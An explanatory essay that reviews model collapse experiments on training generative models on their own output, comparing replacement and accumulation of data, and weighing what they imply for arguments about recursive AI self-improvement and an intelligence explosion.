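# What model collapse experiments imply for self-improving AI training loops

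## The argument that self-improving AI would degrade on its own output

Model collapse is the degradation researchers observe when they train a series of generative models, each on the output of earlier ones. People first worried about it because developers collect training data from the web, which is filling up with machine-written text. Some writers have since gone further and concluded that an AI system cannot make itself more capable by learning from its own output, and that runaway growth in AI capability will therefore never start. Whether the experiments support this depends on details of their design that popular accounts usually leave out.

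### Learning a distribution and sampling from it

A generative model is a program that produces new examples resembling those in its training data. It learns a probability distribution. Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next in the training text. This reduces the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Researchers compute the same average on real text held back from training and call it the test loss. They often report its exponential, the perplexity.

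Sampling text from a language model means repeatedly picking the next token at random, according to the model's probabilities, and appending it to the text. Synthetic data are training data sampled from a model, while real data come from the original source the model is meant to learn, such as human writing or photographs. A generation is one round of the loop, in which developers train a model and then sample data from it to train the next one.

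A finite sample can miss rare cases. A phrase that occurs in one sentence out of a thousand appears once on average in a sample of 1,000 sentences, but there is a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance that it doesn't appear at all. If it is missing and the next model only counts frequencies in that sample, the model gives the phrase a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can recover it. Rare cases like this make up the tails of a distribution, and they disappear first. Real language models generalise instead of counting phrases, so this example greatly simplifies them, but it shows how sampling causes the loss.

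### Good's hypothesis, and the case against it

The argument is directed against an idea that the British mathematician Irving John Good set out in 1965, in a passage that History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He had already written in 1959, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that an "explosion" would occur once a good enough machine began designing a better one. In the 1965 passage, Good gives no reason why each round of design should yield as much as the round before, and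 most of the later dispute is about that gap.

In recursive self-improvement, as writers now use the term, an AI system makes better AI systems, which are in turn better at making AI systems. In the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) connects the term to AI systems' growing ability to write code without human supervision.

The argument from model collapse runs as follows.

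1. Human text is limited, so later models will have to train on text that earlier models produced.
2. Models trained on the output of earlier models degrade, generation after generation.
3. A self-improving AI is a model trained on the output of earlier models, namely its own.
4. So self-improvement decays, and there is no intelligence explosion.

The technology site Hackaday published a clear popular version of this argument in *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (April 2026), an article on Hector Zenil's theoretical paper *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026). The Hackaday writer argues that a language model is a statistical model of its input, so repeatedly adjusting it with its own output will make it converge on a "statistical singularity" instead of the promised AI singularity. The writer concludes that developers must keep supplying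 human data.

The main reply is that developers can avoid the loop in premise 2 by keeping the human data and choosing which synthetic examples to add. If something reliable outside the model chooses them, each accepted example carries information the model lacked, even though the model wrote it.

The Hackaday writer says in one place that models need "external, human-generated data" and in another only that they need external anchoring. The second requirement can be met without human data. Zenil's abstract distinguishes "externally anchored" systems from the fully autonomous ones that degenerate, and an anchor need not be a person. One reader made this point in the comments, giving formal verification and sensor data as examples. Another added that when a training run makes a model worse, its developer deletes the result and restores the previous version. Developers therefore don't have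 to accept decay, but this remedy works only if their tests detect the damage, and a developer who restores the backup every time makes no improvement.

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks because a shortage of human text does not leave training on model output as the only option. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projects that language models will fully use it between 2026 and 2032. It also lists other kinds of data and more efficient learning as possible ways forward, alongside synthetic data.

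Some sceptics about self-improvement do not need premise 2. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* says that scarce data could delay a takeoff, which is a claim about speed. Pickering (2026), in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, accepts that AI systems help to build their successors, but objects that people still select the objectives and that data is checked outside the model. If he is right, today's development loops are not *self*-improvement, and experiments in which models train on their own output without outside intervention are weak evidence about them.

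### Three situations under one name

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which seems plausible partly because people in the public debate conflate three situations in which a model's output influences a later model.

One concern is that people publish AI-written text on the web without labelling it, and developers collect it along with everything else. The first papers on model collapse were about this. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the *Nature* paper that made the term famous, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen to later GPT models once language models had written much of the text online. Press accounts such as Gulf News' *How AI cannibalism could affect ChatGPT and other AI tools* describe the same worry by comparing it to making a photocopy of a photocopy.

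AI-generated text makes up a growing share of the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share had risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, and it was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found 10% in July 2026 on English-language pages from the same archive. Their figure for pages dated after the release of ChatGPT was 35%, but according to the Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and these are not a random subset. The overall estimates probably differ largely because Bestvater and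 colleagues report the raw share of pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for pages that detectors miss. Developers also filter the pages they collect, so the share of synthetic text in a training set may be quite different from its share of the web.

Developers also make synthetic data on purpose. They choose the model that generates the data, decide what it should generate and discard part of the output. Transformer gives an example from mathematics, in which a model generates many problems, the developer keeps those that pass checks, and the next model trains on them. Companies also train smaller, cheaper models on the output of their largest ones, which is called distillation. Because the larger model is stronger, the smaller one can learn a great deal from purely synthetic text without any model having improved itself.

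Good's hypothesis concerns another case, a system that works on making itself or its successor more capable. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines a system as self-improving when it helps produce a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". The evaluator can be a proof checker, a test suite, another model or a person. The survey calls the process bounded self-refinement when the evaluator is fixed and external, and open-ended recursive self-improvement when the system also changes the criteria by which it improves. Nearly all of the papers it covers study the bounded kind.

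Some of this self-improvement consists of training on self-generated text, and the collapse experiments are relevant to that part. But an AI system that writes a faster training program for its successor need not add any text to the successor's training data. Good's reasoning was about machines that design machines, and premise 3 replaces design with imitation. That replacement might still be defensible (perhaps systems that design their successors hit a similar limit), but it needs its own argument.

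### Why "collapse" needs a stated measure

Premise 2 has a different problem, which is that "degrade" can mean many things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, annotated 28 papers on model collapse by hand and found eight definitions of the term, which they group into three families.

| Family | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Rising test loss | The loss on real data gets much worse, fast (how much is often left undefined) |
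| | The loss is higher, by any amount, than after training on real data alone |
| | The loss grows without limit over the generations |
| Deformed distribution | Variance shrinks towards zero, so that outputs become nearly identical |
| | Whole clusters of real data disappear or blur into each other |
| | The tails disappear |
| | The model produces examples that the real data would never contain |
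| Less benefit from more data | Test loss no longer falls with the amount of data in the way it does for real data |

Whether an experiment shows collapse can depend on which of these definitions is used. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Alemohammad and colleagues trained image generators on a growing mix of real and synthetic photographs of faces. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Two groups read this graph correctly but reached different conclusions. Alemohammad and colleagues called the result collapse because the images had become worse than those of a model trained on real data alone. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the curve had stopped rising.

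Even within one simple loop, different measures can move for different reasons. Suppose a program draws *n* numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them, draws *n* numbers from that one, and so on. The squared distance between the curve after *t* rounds and the original (a measure known as the Wasserstein distance) has two parts:

(μₜ − μ₀)² + (σₜ − σ₀)²

Here μ is the centre of the curve and σ its spread. The centre takes a small random step in each round, so the first part of the distance, averaged over many runs, grows without limit. The spread shrinks towards zero and the rare values vanish, but on average this adds only a limited amount to the distance. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a researcher who plotted only the distance could easily attribute its rise to the loss of rare values when the centre's movement had caused it.

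The forecast by Schaeffer and coauthors also depends on the definition of collapse. For models trained on real and synthetic data together, they expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in test loss, but they do expect some loss of the distribution's tails and cannot say how much. Theirs is a position paper, and Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation study that it defends against the pessimists, but its count of definitions does not depend on that dispute.

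### Four questions for every experiment

Experiments on training loops differ in so many ways that their headlines are hard to compare. Four questions bring out most of what matters.

1. *What happens to the old data?* Under replacement, each generation's synthetic data take the place of all earlier data. Under accumulation, they join the earlier data, including the real data. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the papers which first raised the alarm assumed replacement, and that test loss stays bounded in later work on accumulation.

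2. *What outside information enters?* It may be fresh human text, or the verdict of a verifier, meaning whatever accepts or rejects synthetic examples. A verifier is an outside check only if its verdict does not depend on the model in training. In a closed loop the examples, the targets and the judgement of quality all come from the model itself.

3. *What do the researchers measure?* Test loss, variety of output and the share of problems solved can move in opposite directions in the same run. A model that solves more mathematics problems may also have lost rare phrasings that nobody tested for.

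4. *How many generations did they run?* Two or three rounds of improvement do not show that the improvement would continue, and a proof that a loop collapses eventually may concern a future that no developer will reach. Schaeffer and colleagues examined a simple loop in which every generation re-estimates a histogram from a fixed number of samples. Such a loop always ends with a single surviving outcome, but the expected wait grows in proportion to the number of samples, and for data on the scale of the web they put it at trillions of models. Rare outcomes go much sooner: one that should turn up once per sample has, as with the phrase above, a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round.

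## Training each model only on its predecessor's text

Most claims about model collapse go back to one experiment. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues released it as a preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, in May 2023 and published a revised version in *Nature* in July 2024. They studied a nearly pure form of replacement. In the preprint they attributed irreversible defects to the "use of model-generated content in training", which they changed to "indiscriminate use" in the *Nature* version. The added word narrows the claim to loops like this one, where nobody checks the text before the next model trains on it.

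### The OPT experiment

Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Training a model from scratch in every round would have used too much energy, so they fine-tuned the already trained model (trained it further) on wikitext2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning lowered the model's perplexity on this task from 115 to 34, which means it was then about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

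The fine-tuned model then generated the training data for the next one. The researchers cut the Wikipedia text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, producing a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and produced its own, and so on for nine generations. The researchers repeated the chain five times with different random seeds.

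Two details of this procedure affect how to interpret the results. The researchers report that the prompts came from the real articles in every generation, so some human text kept entering the loop even when no model trained on it directly. The models also wrote by beam search, keeping the five most probable continuations at each step instead of picking tokens at random. Beam search favours common phrasing, so it makes rare text rarer even before chance has any effect.

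In the first run, the later models saw no original training data, and Shumailov and colleagues report a loss of 20 to 28 perplexity points. They plot the perplexity of each generation but do not print the values. *Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a perplexity of 53 for the ninth generation. In the second run, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and the same summary gives a perplexity of 37. The two runs are not fully comparable, because the models in the second made ten passes over their data and those in the first made five. The ninth model in the first run still predicted Wikipedia text far better than OPT had before any fine-tuning.

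In the best-known result, successive generations of models continued the same prompt, a passage about who designed English parish churches in the Perpendicular style. The first model produced a muddled paragraph on revival architecture, and the next wrote about St Peter's Basilica "in Rome or St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires". The fifth generation listed languages into which something had been translated. The ninth described some of the world's largest populations of black-tailed jackrabbits, then of white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed ones. A single continuation of a single prompt is weak evidence, though, and the first model, fine-tuned only on human text, had already dated an "18th-century" church to the late 19th century.

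Repetition like this is a common fault of language models, so Shumailov and colleagues checked whether it was causing the decline. They added a penalty for repeated phrases and ran the chain again. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, because the penalty pushed the models towards continuations that fitted less well.

Shumailov and colleagues got more systematic evidence by using the first model to score the text of its descendants. Over the generations, more and more of that text was text to which the first model assigned high probability. A long tail of sequences that the first model would almost never have produced also appeared. The models were losing variety and adding errors of their own. The preprint called these "only early signs" of collapse, which is more cautious than most later accounts of the experiment.

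Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this result counts as collapse only in the sense that the models produce text the real data would never contain. They read the perplexity curves as rising at first, then falling back and levelling off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model. That range probably spans both runs, since in the figures above the ninth generation's perplexity is 56% higher without original data and 9% higher with a tenth of it kept. They are right that perplexity does not grow without limit here. But average perplexity is a poor measure of what happens to rare text, so a plateau does not show that the tails survived. Nine generations are also too few to show that the plateau would last, and part of the stability may come from the real prompts and from starting with a pretrained model.

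### Three sources of error

In the *Nature* version, Shumailov and colleagues attribute the damage to three kinds of error, which can compound over generations.

They consider sampling error the main kind of error. It removed the rare phrase in the earlier example, and it would disappear if the samples were infinitely large.

A model with limited expressiveness cannot represent the distribution it is meant to learn. If the data form two separate bell curves and the model can fit only one, it will put probability in the empty middle, however much data it is trained on. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the second model is trained on data from a model of the same kind and can represent those data perfectly.

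Imperfect training can cause errors even with unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive model, for example because the training method favours some solutions over others. A more expressive model does not always help, since it may correct for noise in the sample or learn the noise.

### What copying frequencies does to variety

Sampling error is the only one of the three that is easy to calculate exactly. Suppose that each model simply copies the frequencies it finds in *N* samples from its predecessor. Let *pᵢ* be the probability of outcome *i*, and define diversity as

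D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

This is the chance that two random draws from the model give different outcomes. Now draw twice from the next model. With probability 1/*N*, both draws copy the same item in the sample, and then they are certain to match. Otherwise they copy two separate items, which differ with probability *D*, as before. The expected diversity after one generation is therefore *D*(1 − 1/*N*), and after *t* generations it is

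D × (1 − 1/N)ᵗ

After 100 generations, about 37% of the original diversity is left with *N* = 100, and about 90% with *N* = 1,000. Larger samples slow the loss in proportion to their size but don't stop it.

Such a loop always ends with a single surviving outcome. Shumailov and colleagues show that each outcome's probability of being the survivor equals its original probability.

Schaeffer and colleagues estimate how long this takes by multiplying the number of samples, *N*, by the entropy of the original distribution, −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, which is another measure of variety. The entropy factor is correct for two outcomes but overstates the time when there are many. Any two items in a generation have a 1/*N* chance of descending from the same item one generation earlier, and all *N* lines of descent take about 2*N* generations on average to merge. The expected time is therefore at most about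 2*N* generations, however varied the original data. The correction makes no practical difference to their argument, because for web-scale data even 2*N* is far more models than anyone will train.

Shumailov and colleagues can answer that total collapse was never their main concern. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the tails, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. The same calculation shows how far apart the two are. Take the one-in-a-thousand phrase from the earlier example, again with *N* = 1,000:

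| Generations | Expected diversity left | Chance that the phrase is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 37% |
| 10 | 99% | 84% |
| 100 | 90% | 98% |

After ten generations, most phrases this rare have vanished, but a researcher who tracked only diversity would see almost nothing wrong. A larger corpus protects any particular phrase, though it also contains new rare phrases. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove more generally that in this kind of loop, the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus.

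It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. They generalise, so they can write a phrase that was missing from their training data. But if an arbitrary fact drops out of the data, such as an obscure composer's birth date, they can't infer it from the remaining text.

### The bell curve with a wandering centre

The *Nature* paper also analyses the bell-curve loop described earlier. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the curve's spread shrinks to zero with probability 1, while its expected squared distance from the original curve grows without limit. The size of the centre's random steps determines how fast this distance grows.

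The average of *n* random numbers misses the true centre by a small amount, and the variance of that miss is σ²/*n*, where σ is the current spread. In each round the new centre therefore takes a random step away from the last one. The researchers estimate the variance with a formula that is correct on average, so the mean of σ² over many runs stays at its original value, σ₀². The steps are independent of direction, so their variances add up:

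average of (μₜ − μ₀)² = t × σ₀² / n

The centre's average contribution to the squared distance has no upper limit. After 100 rounds with *n* = 100 it equals σ₀², which corresponds to a typical error of one original standard deviation. The spread's contribution, (σₜ − σ₀)², never averages more than 2σ₀². Schaeffer and colleagues write that the spread's contribution tends to zero, but it approaches σ₀² in any run whose spread has vanished. They are still right to attribute the unlimited growth to the centre, because the spread's average contribution is bounded.

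In almost every run, the spread shrinks, so the centre moves in smaller and smaller steps and settles, typically about one original standard deviation from where it began. The program ends up producing nearly identical numbers around a somewhat wrong value. The average in the theorem still diverges because in a few runs the spread happens to grow first, and the centre then travels very far.

Suresh and colleagues find that the spread disappears over roughly *n* rounds, so the timescale again depends on the sample size. In a related simulation for the preprint, Shumailov and colleagues fitted a pair of bell curves to 1,000 points per round. The fit was visibly distorted by round 50 and had shrunk almost to a point by round 2,000. They also show that the expected distance stays finite only if the number of samples grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds.

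All of these proofs assume full replacement, where each dataset contains only output from the newest model. The paper's general framework also allows a dataset to include data from the previous round and original data, but the proofs set both of those shares to zero. The published text originally named the wrong pair of shares, an error that Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) fixed in an *Author Correction*.

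### A later test on larger models

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran a replacement loop on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are small by current standards but have more than fifty times as many parameters as OPT-125M. They wanted to know which parts of a language disappear first. They based their predictions on research into iterated learning, which studies how a language changes when each generation learns it from the one before. A central result is that a chain of ideal learners ends up reflecting the learners' prior expectations, whatever the starting language.

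The researchers began with 50,000 passages of human text. In each of ten generations, they replaced the training data with 50,000 continuations of short prompts generated by the current model. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model, not the latest one, on this new text, so that damage could pass between generations only through the text. They ran every condition with five random seeds.

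With LLaMA-2, the loss of variety closely tracked how rare a grammatical construction was. Guo and colleagues sorted 50 constructions into four groups by frequency and measured the variety, or entropy, within each group. By the tenth generation, the rarest group had kept 32% of its original entropy and the most common group 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, survived for 4.2 generations on average, and basic sentence patterns for 8.7. Irregular verb forms fell by 43%. The models were writing "wringed" for "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the last.

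Guo and colleagues argue that ordinary accounts of model collapse predict uniform decay and so can't explain this order. That seems too strong, because copying frequencies from a finite sample already removes rare items first, and in their own data how common a construction was correlates at 0.73 with how long it lasted. Their method of generating text also contributed, because it excluded the least probable tokens at every step. The experiment is better evidence that the loss of tails, which the OPT study could observe only indirectly, happens in larger models and within a few generations.

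Sentences with similar meanings became more consistent in structure at first, then less so. The score for this consistency was 0.41 in the human seed text, rose to 0.47 by the third generation, and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Accuracy on a separate test, which checks whether a model can interpret new combinations of familiar words and structures, rose from 0.34 to 0.39 and then fell to 0.21. An experiment that stopped after three generations could have been reported as evidence that the model was improving itself. The initial rise also occurred when training started from artificial text with no irregularities, so the cleaning up of messy data doesn't fully explain it.

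### No step selects for quality

In the loops described so far, each model is trained to reproduce its predecessor's text, so the best possible outcome is that the last model is identical to the first. That would happen if every model learned perfectly from unlimited samples, but even an identical copy would not be good enough for some purposes. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) points out that a faithful copy goes out of date as the world changes, and recommends checking copies against the world.

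Copying frequencies also leaves quality unchanged on average, because the expected probability of any output is the same after a round as before it. If 30% of the proofs a model writes are valid, then 30% will be valid in every later generation, averaged over many chains. In any one chain, the share drifts up or down by chance until a single proof remains, and there is a 30% chance that this proof is valid. Real models also make the other two kinds of error, and a random change to a correct proof is much more likely to break it than to improve it. Nothing removes the broken proofs, so they go into the next model's training data with the rest.

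A developer who wants a better model has to prefer some outputs to others. Shumailov and colleagues left that step out on purpose, since they were asking what happens when developers collect web text without knowing where it came from. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about self-improvement in general, but it does count against the hope that a model could get better just by training on everything it writes.

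Guo and colleagues tested the effect of selection by discarding 30% of the passages in each generation, either at random or by choosing those that scored worst on three tasks. The tasks checked whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether it contradicted itself and whether a summary preserved its meaning. Random removal made no detectable difference, and the structure score still fell to 0.33. With selection, the score peaked at 0.51 in the fifth generation and was 0.48 in the tenth, higher than that of the original human text.

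The scores came from LLaMA-2-13B, a larger model than the ones in training, so this loop does not show a model improving on its own. Selection also protected some features much better than others. Irregular verbs, which none of the three tasks rewarded directly, still declined by 15%.

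## Keeping the old data and adding the new

In the first OPT-125M chain, the original articles dropped out of the training data after one generation. Developers have little reason to discard old data, since a company that collects a new web corpus usually still has the old one, and most of the old pages are still online. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the damage comes from deleting the old data. They ran each loop with new data replacing the old, ran it again with new data added to the old, and compared the test loss.

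### Language models trained on children's stories

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a new language model from scratch in every generation instead of fine-tuning an existing one. To limit the compute this required, they used TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. Even models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn to write coherent English from it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so they are real data only in the sense that they are what the first model is meant to learn.

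The researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and 125 million. After each generation, the newest model generated a dataset as large as the original TinyStories dataset. The researchers then trained the next model from scratch, with one pass over either the new dataset alone or the new dataset plus all earlier data. When they kept the earlier data, the original stories made up a quarter of the fourth model's training data.

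| Model | Test loss, first generation | Fourth generation, accumulation | Fourth generation, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 125 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

When new data replaced the old, the GPT-2 chain kept getting worse through the tenth generation, when its loss reached 2.91 and its perplexity had risen from about 6 to about 18. By the eighth generation, the largest Llama model's output included the phrase "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When new data was added to the old, the fifth generation of the GPT-2 model still produced a readable story about a boy and his garden.

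The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 1.0, sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.3, a token that was twice as probable as another becomes about ten times as probable, so rare wording almost disappears from the output. With replacement at 0.3, the GPT-2 model's loss reached 5.82 in the fourth generation and 9.85 in the tenth. With accumulation at 0.3, its loss in the fourth generation was 1.75, almost the same as at 1.0.

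The loss fell under accumulation, which is surprising because no new real data entered the loop. This was probably because the first models had not finished learning from the stories. Each model made only one pass over its data, and the accumulated dataset was four times as large by the fourth generation, so the fourth model got four times as much training. A side experiment with a fifth of the stories supports this explanation. The first GPT-2 model in that experiment had a loss of 2.56, and accumulation reduced it to 2.28 by the fourth generation. But when the researchers let the first model make three passes over the real stories, its loss was 1.99, so repeating the real data reduced the loss more than adding synthetic data did.

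Under replacement, each model also trained on much less text, which complicates the comparison. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the dataset grew as fast as it did when old data was kept, but consisted entirely of the newest model's output. The loss in the fourth generation was 2.18, better than the 2.39 under ordinary replacement but still much worse than the first model's 1.82. More text helped, but it did not make up for losing the old text. The control does not isolate the effect of the real stories, though, because it also left out the earliest models' output, which was closer to the original text than later models' output was.

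### Molecules and faces

The same comparison gave a similar result for a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into data in small steps. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained one on 40,000 three-dimensional arrangements of atoms in drug-like molecules and ran the loop for eight generations. Test loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation, but under replacement it jumped as soon as a model trained on synthetic molecules and then barely rose further.

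Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. The researchers used variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a short list of numbers and learn to rebuild the image from it. They generate new faces by running the rebuilding step on random numbers. The training images came from CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs, and each model generated 163,000 faces of its own. The chain ended up producing a single face over and over when new data replaced the old. Test error still rose when the data accumulated, though much more slowly. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories largely vanished.

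Yet when the researchers gave the last model trained on accumulated data real photographs to compress and rebuild, it reproduced glasses and hats accurately. They suggest that the model could still represent these details but had assigned them to a smaller region of its internal code, so random sampling seldom produced them. If so, testing whether a model can represent a detail can fail to reveal that it now generates that detail less often.

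In their summary, Gerstgrasser and colleagues include the face experiment among the cases where accumulation "avoids" collapse, meaning that the error stays bounded. When they discuss the experiment itself, they say more cautiously that accumulation slowed collapse. A slow rise in error over a limited number of generations is consistent with either description.

### Why the error stays bounded in linear regression

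Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a bound for linear regression, which is simple enough to work through in full. Suppose that an output depends on *d* inputs through a fixed set of weights, *w*\*, plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from *T* real examples. Because of the noise it misses them slightly, by an amount *e*₁, and its expected test error (leaving out the noise that no model could predict) is

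V = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

In each later generation, the newest model predicts outputs for the same inputs, and the program adds fresh noise of the same size. A model fitted to this batch alone would have its predecessor's weights plus a new error, *eₙ*. The errors are independent, and each has the same expected squared size, V.

Under replacement, the new weights are simply

wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ

The misses are equally likely to go in any direction, so their expected squares add up, as they did for the centre of the bell curve. After *n* fits, the expected error is *n* × V. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe proved this first, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues adapted their method.

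Under accumulation, the fit to the whole pool is the average of the fits to the *n* separate batches, because all the batches have the same inputs. The *n* − 1 older batches average out to wₙ₋₁, since that is how the previous model got its weights. The new batch is centred on wₙ₋₁ too, because the previous model generated it. The only thing that can move the new model is the latest miss, and it counts for just one batch in *n*:

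wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

Dividing a miss by *n* divides its square by *n*², so the expected error after *n* fits is

V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

However many terms it has, the sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The control with a growing but purely synthetic dataset falls in between. All *n* batches come from the previous model, and the average of their *n* independent misses adds V/*n* to the expected squared error. The total is V × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows like the logarithm of *n* and has no upper limit. If the first model has an error of 0.1, the three loops compare as follows.

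| Fits | Replacement | Growing, all synthetic | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.163 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.164 |

The real data make up a tenth of the pool at the tenth fit and only a thousandth at the thousandth, but the error hardly changes between the two. Accumulation works here because each new model has less influence over the pool than the one before, so later models settle close to the first, which was fit to the real data alone.

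The proof assumes that the misses have no preferred direction, which is true of sampling noise but often not of real generators. Suppose that every model also shifts its output by the same fixed amount, *b*, as a low temperature does when it favours common phrasing. Accumulation divides each shift by *n* as well, but the shifts are all in the same direction, so they add up to *b* × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*). This sum grows without limit but very slowly, reaching about 6.5*b* after 1,000 generations, compared with 999*b* under replacement. Systematic errors like this could explain why the autoencoders kept getting worse under accumulation, though Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not settle the cause.

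### Other models and a fixed training budget

Linear regression is much simpler than a language model. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the bound beyond it to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression, which predicts probabilities instead of quantities. With enough data, the error of such a model is approximately an average of small contributions from each example, so the argument about averages applies again, with the same factor of π²/6.

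The proof requires large datasets and a model that can represent the real data exactly. It also assumes that the inputs always come from a known distribution and that the models generate only the outputs. A language model that writes whole stories breaks this last assumption, because the text it has written so far is the input for its next word. The evidence for a bound in language models is therefore experimental.

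Much of that evidence comes from Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, who repeated the comparison in settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used to demonstrate collapse. One was the bell-curve loop. Under accumulation with *n* numbers per round, they proved that the variance, averaged over many runs, levels off at

σ₀² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

With *n* = 100, that is 98.4% of the original variance. The centre's average squared error levels off at the remaining 1.6% of σ₀², whereas under replacement it reaches 100% of σ₀² after 100 rounds and keeps growing. The first model, fitted to 100 real numbers, has an error of 1% of σ₀², so here too accumulation multiplies that error by about 1.64.

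Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 instruction-following examples and continued for ten generations. At all three sizes, loss on real examples rose under replacement and stayed stable under accumulation. These models are far larger than the ones trained on TinyStories but, as in the OPT experiment, each generation only adjusted a model that had already learned from a great deal of human text.

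With full accumulation, the tenth model has to train on ten times as much data as the first, which a developer with a fixed budget may not be able to afford. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a version in which the pool keeps growing but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. They used five settings: fitting bell curves, linear regression, smoothing scattered data points, fine-tuning, and pretraining on TinyStories. In all five, the test loss was between the losses for replacement and full accumulation. It usually levelled off, though at a higher value than with full accumulation.

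The regression argument explains why the loss can level off even though the share of real examples in each sample keeps falling. Each model still contributes only one batch in *n* to the pool, so the pool stabilises. Each model's estimate of the pool is less accurate, though, because a small sample adds its own noise. For the centre of a bell curve, a similar calculation gives a final error about three times the first model's, instead of 1.64 times.

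The two follow-up papers share several authors with the original, so they are not independent confirmation. However, Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that two other groups (Marchi et al. and Seddik et al.) published theoretical results on similar loops shortly after the first version of the Gerstgrasser paper, and that Marchi's group found the same 1/n² pattern.

### The dispute over image generators

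The main challenge to this conclusion comes from Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, which first appeared as a preprint in July 2023. "MAD" stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, a name the researchers chose by analogy with mad cow disease. They distinguish three loops:

- In the fully synthetic loop, every model after the first trains only on the output of earlier models.
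- In the synthetic augmentation loop, a fixed set of real data stays in the training set and synthetic data join it.
- In the fresh data loop, each generation gets new real data along with synthetic data.

The researchers measured how far the generated images were from real ones overall. They also scored quality, the share of generated images that lie close to some real image, and diversity, the share of real images that lie close to some generated one. In the fully synthetic loop, quality and diversity both fell over the generations. The researchers also tried sampling only the most typical outputs, as many developers do because these look better. This preserved quality but made diversity fall even faster.

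Alemohammad and colleagues disagree with Gerstgrasser and colleagues about the face experiment described earlier, in which the error levelled off after the fifth generation. The data fully accumulated in that experiment, since the original 70,000 photographs stayed in the training set throughout and each model added 70,000 generated faces. Alemohammad and colleagues nevertheless concluded that fixed real data "only delays the inevitable degradation".

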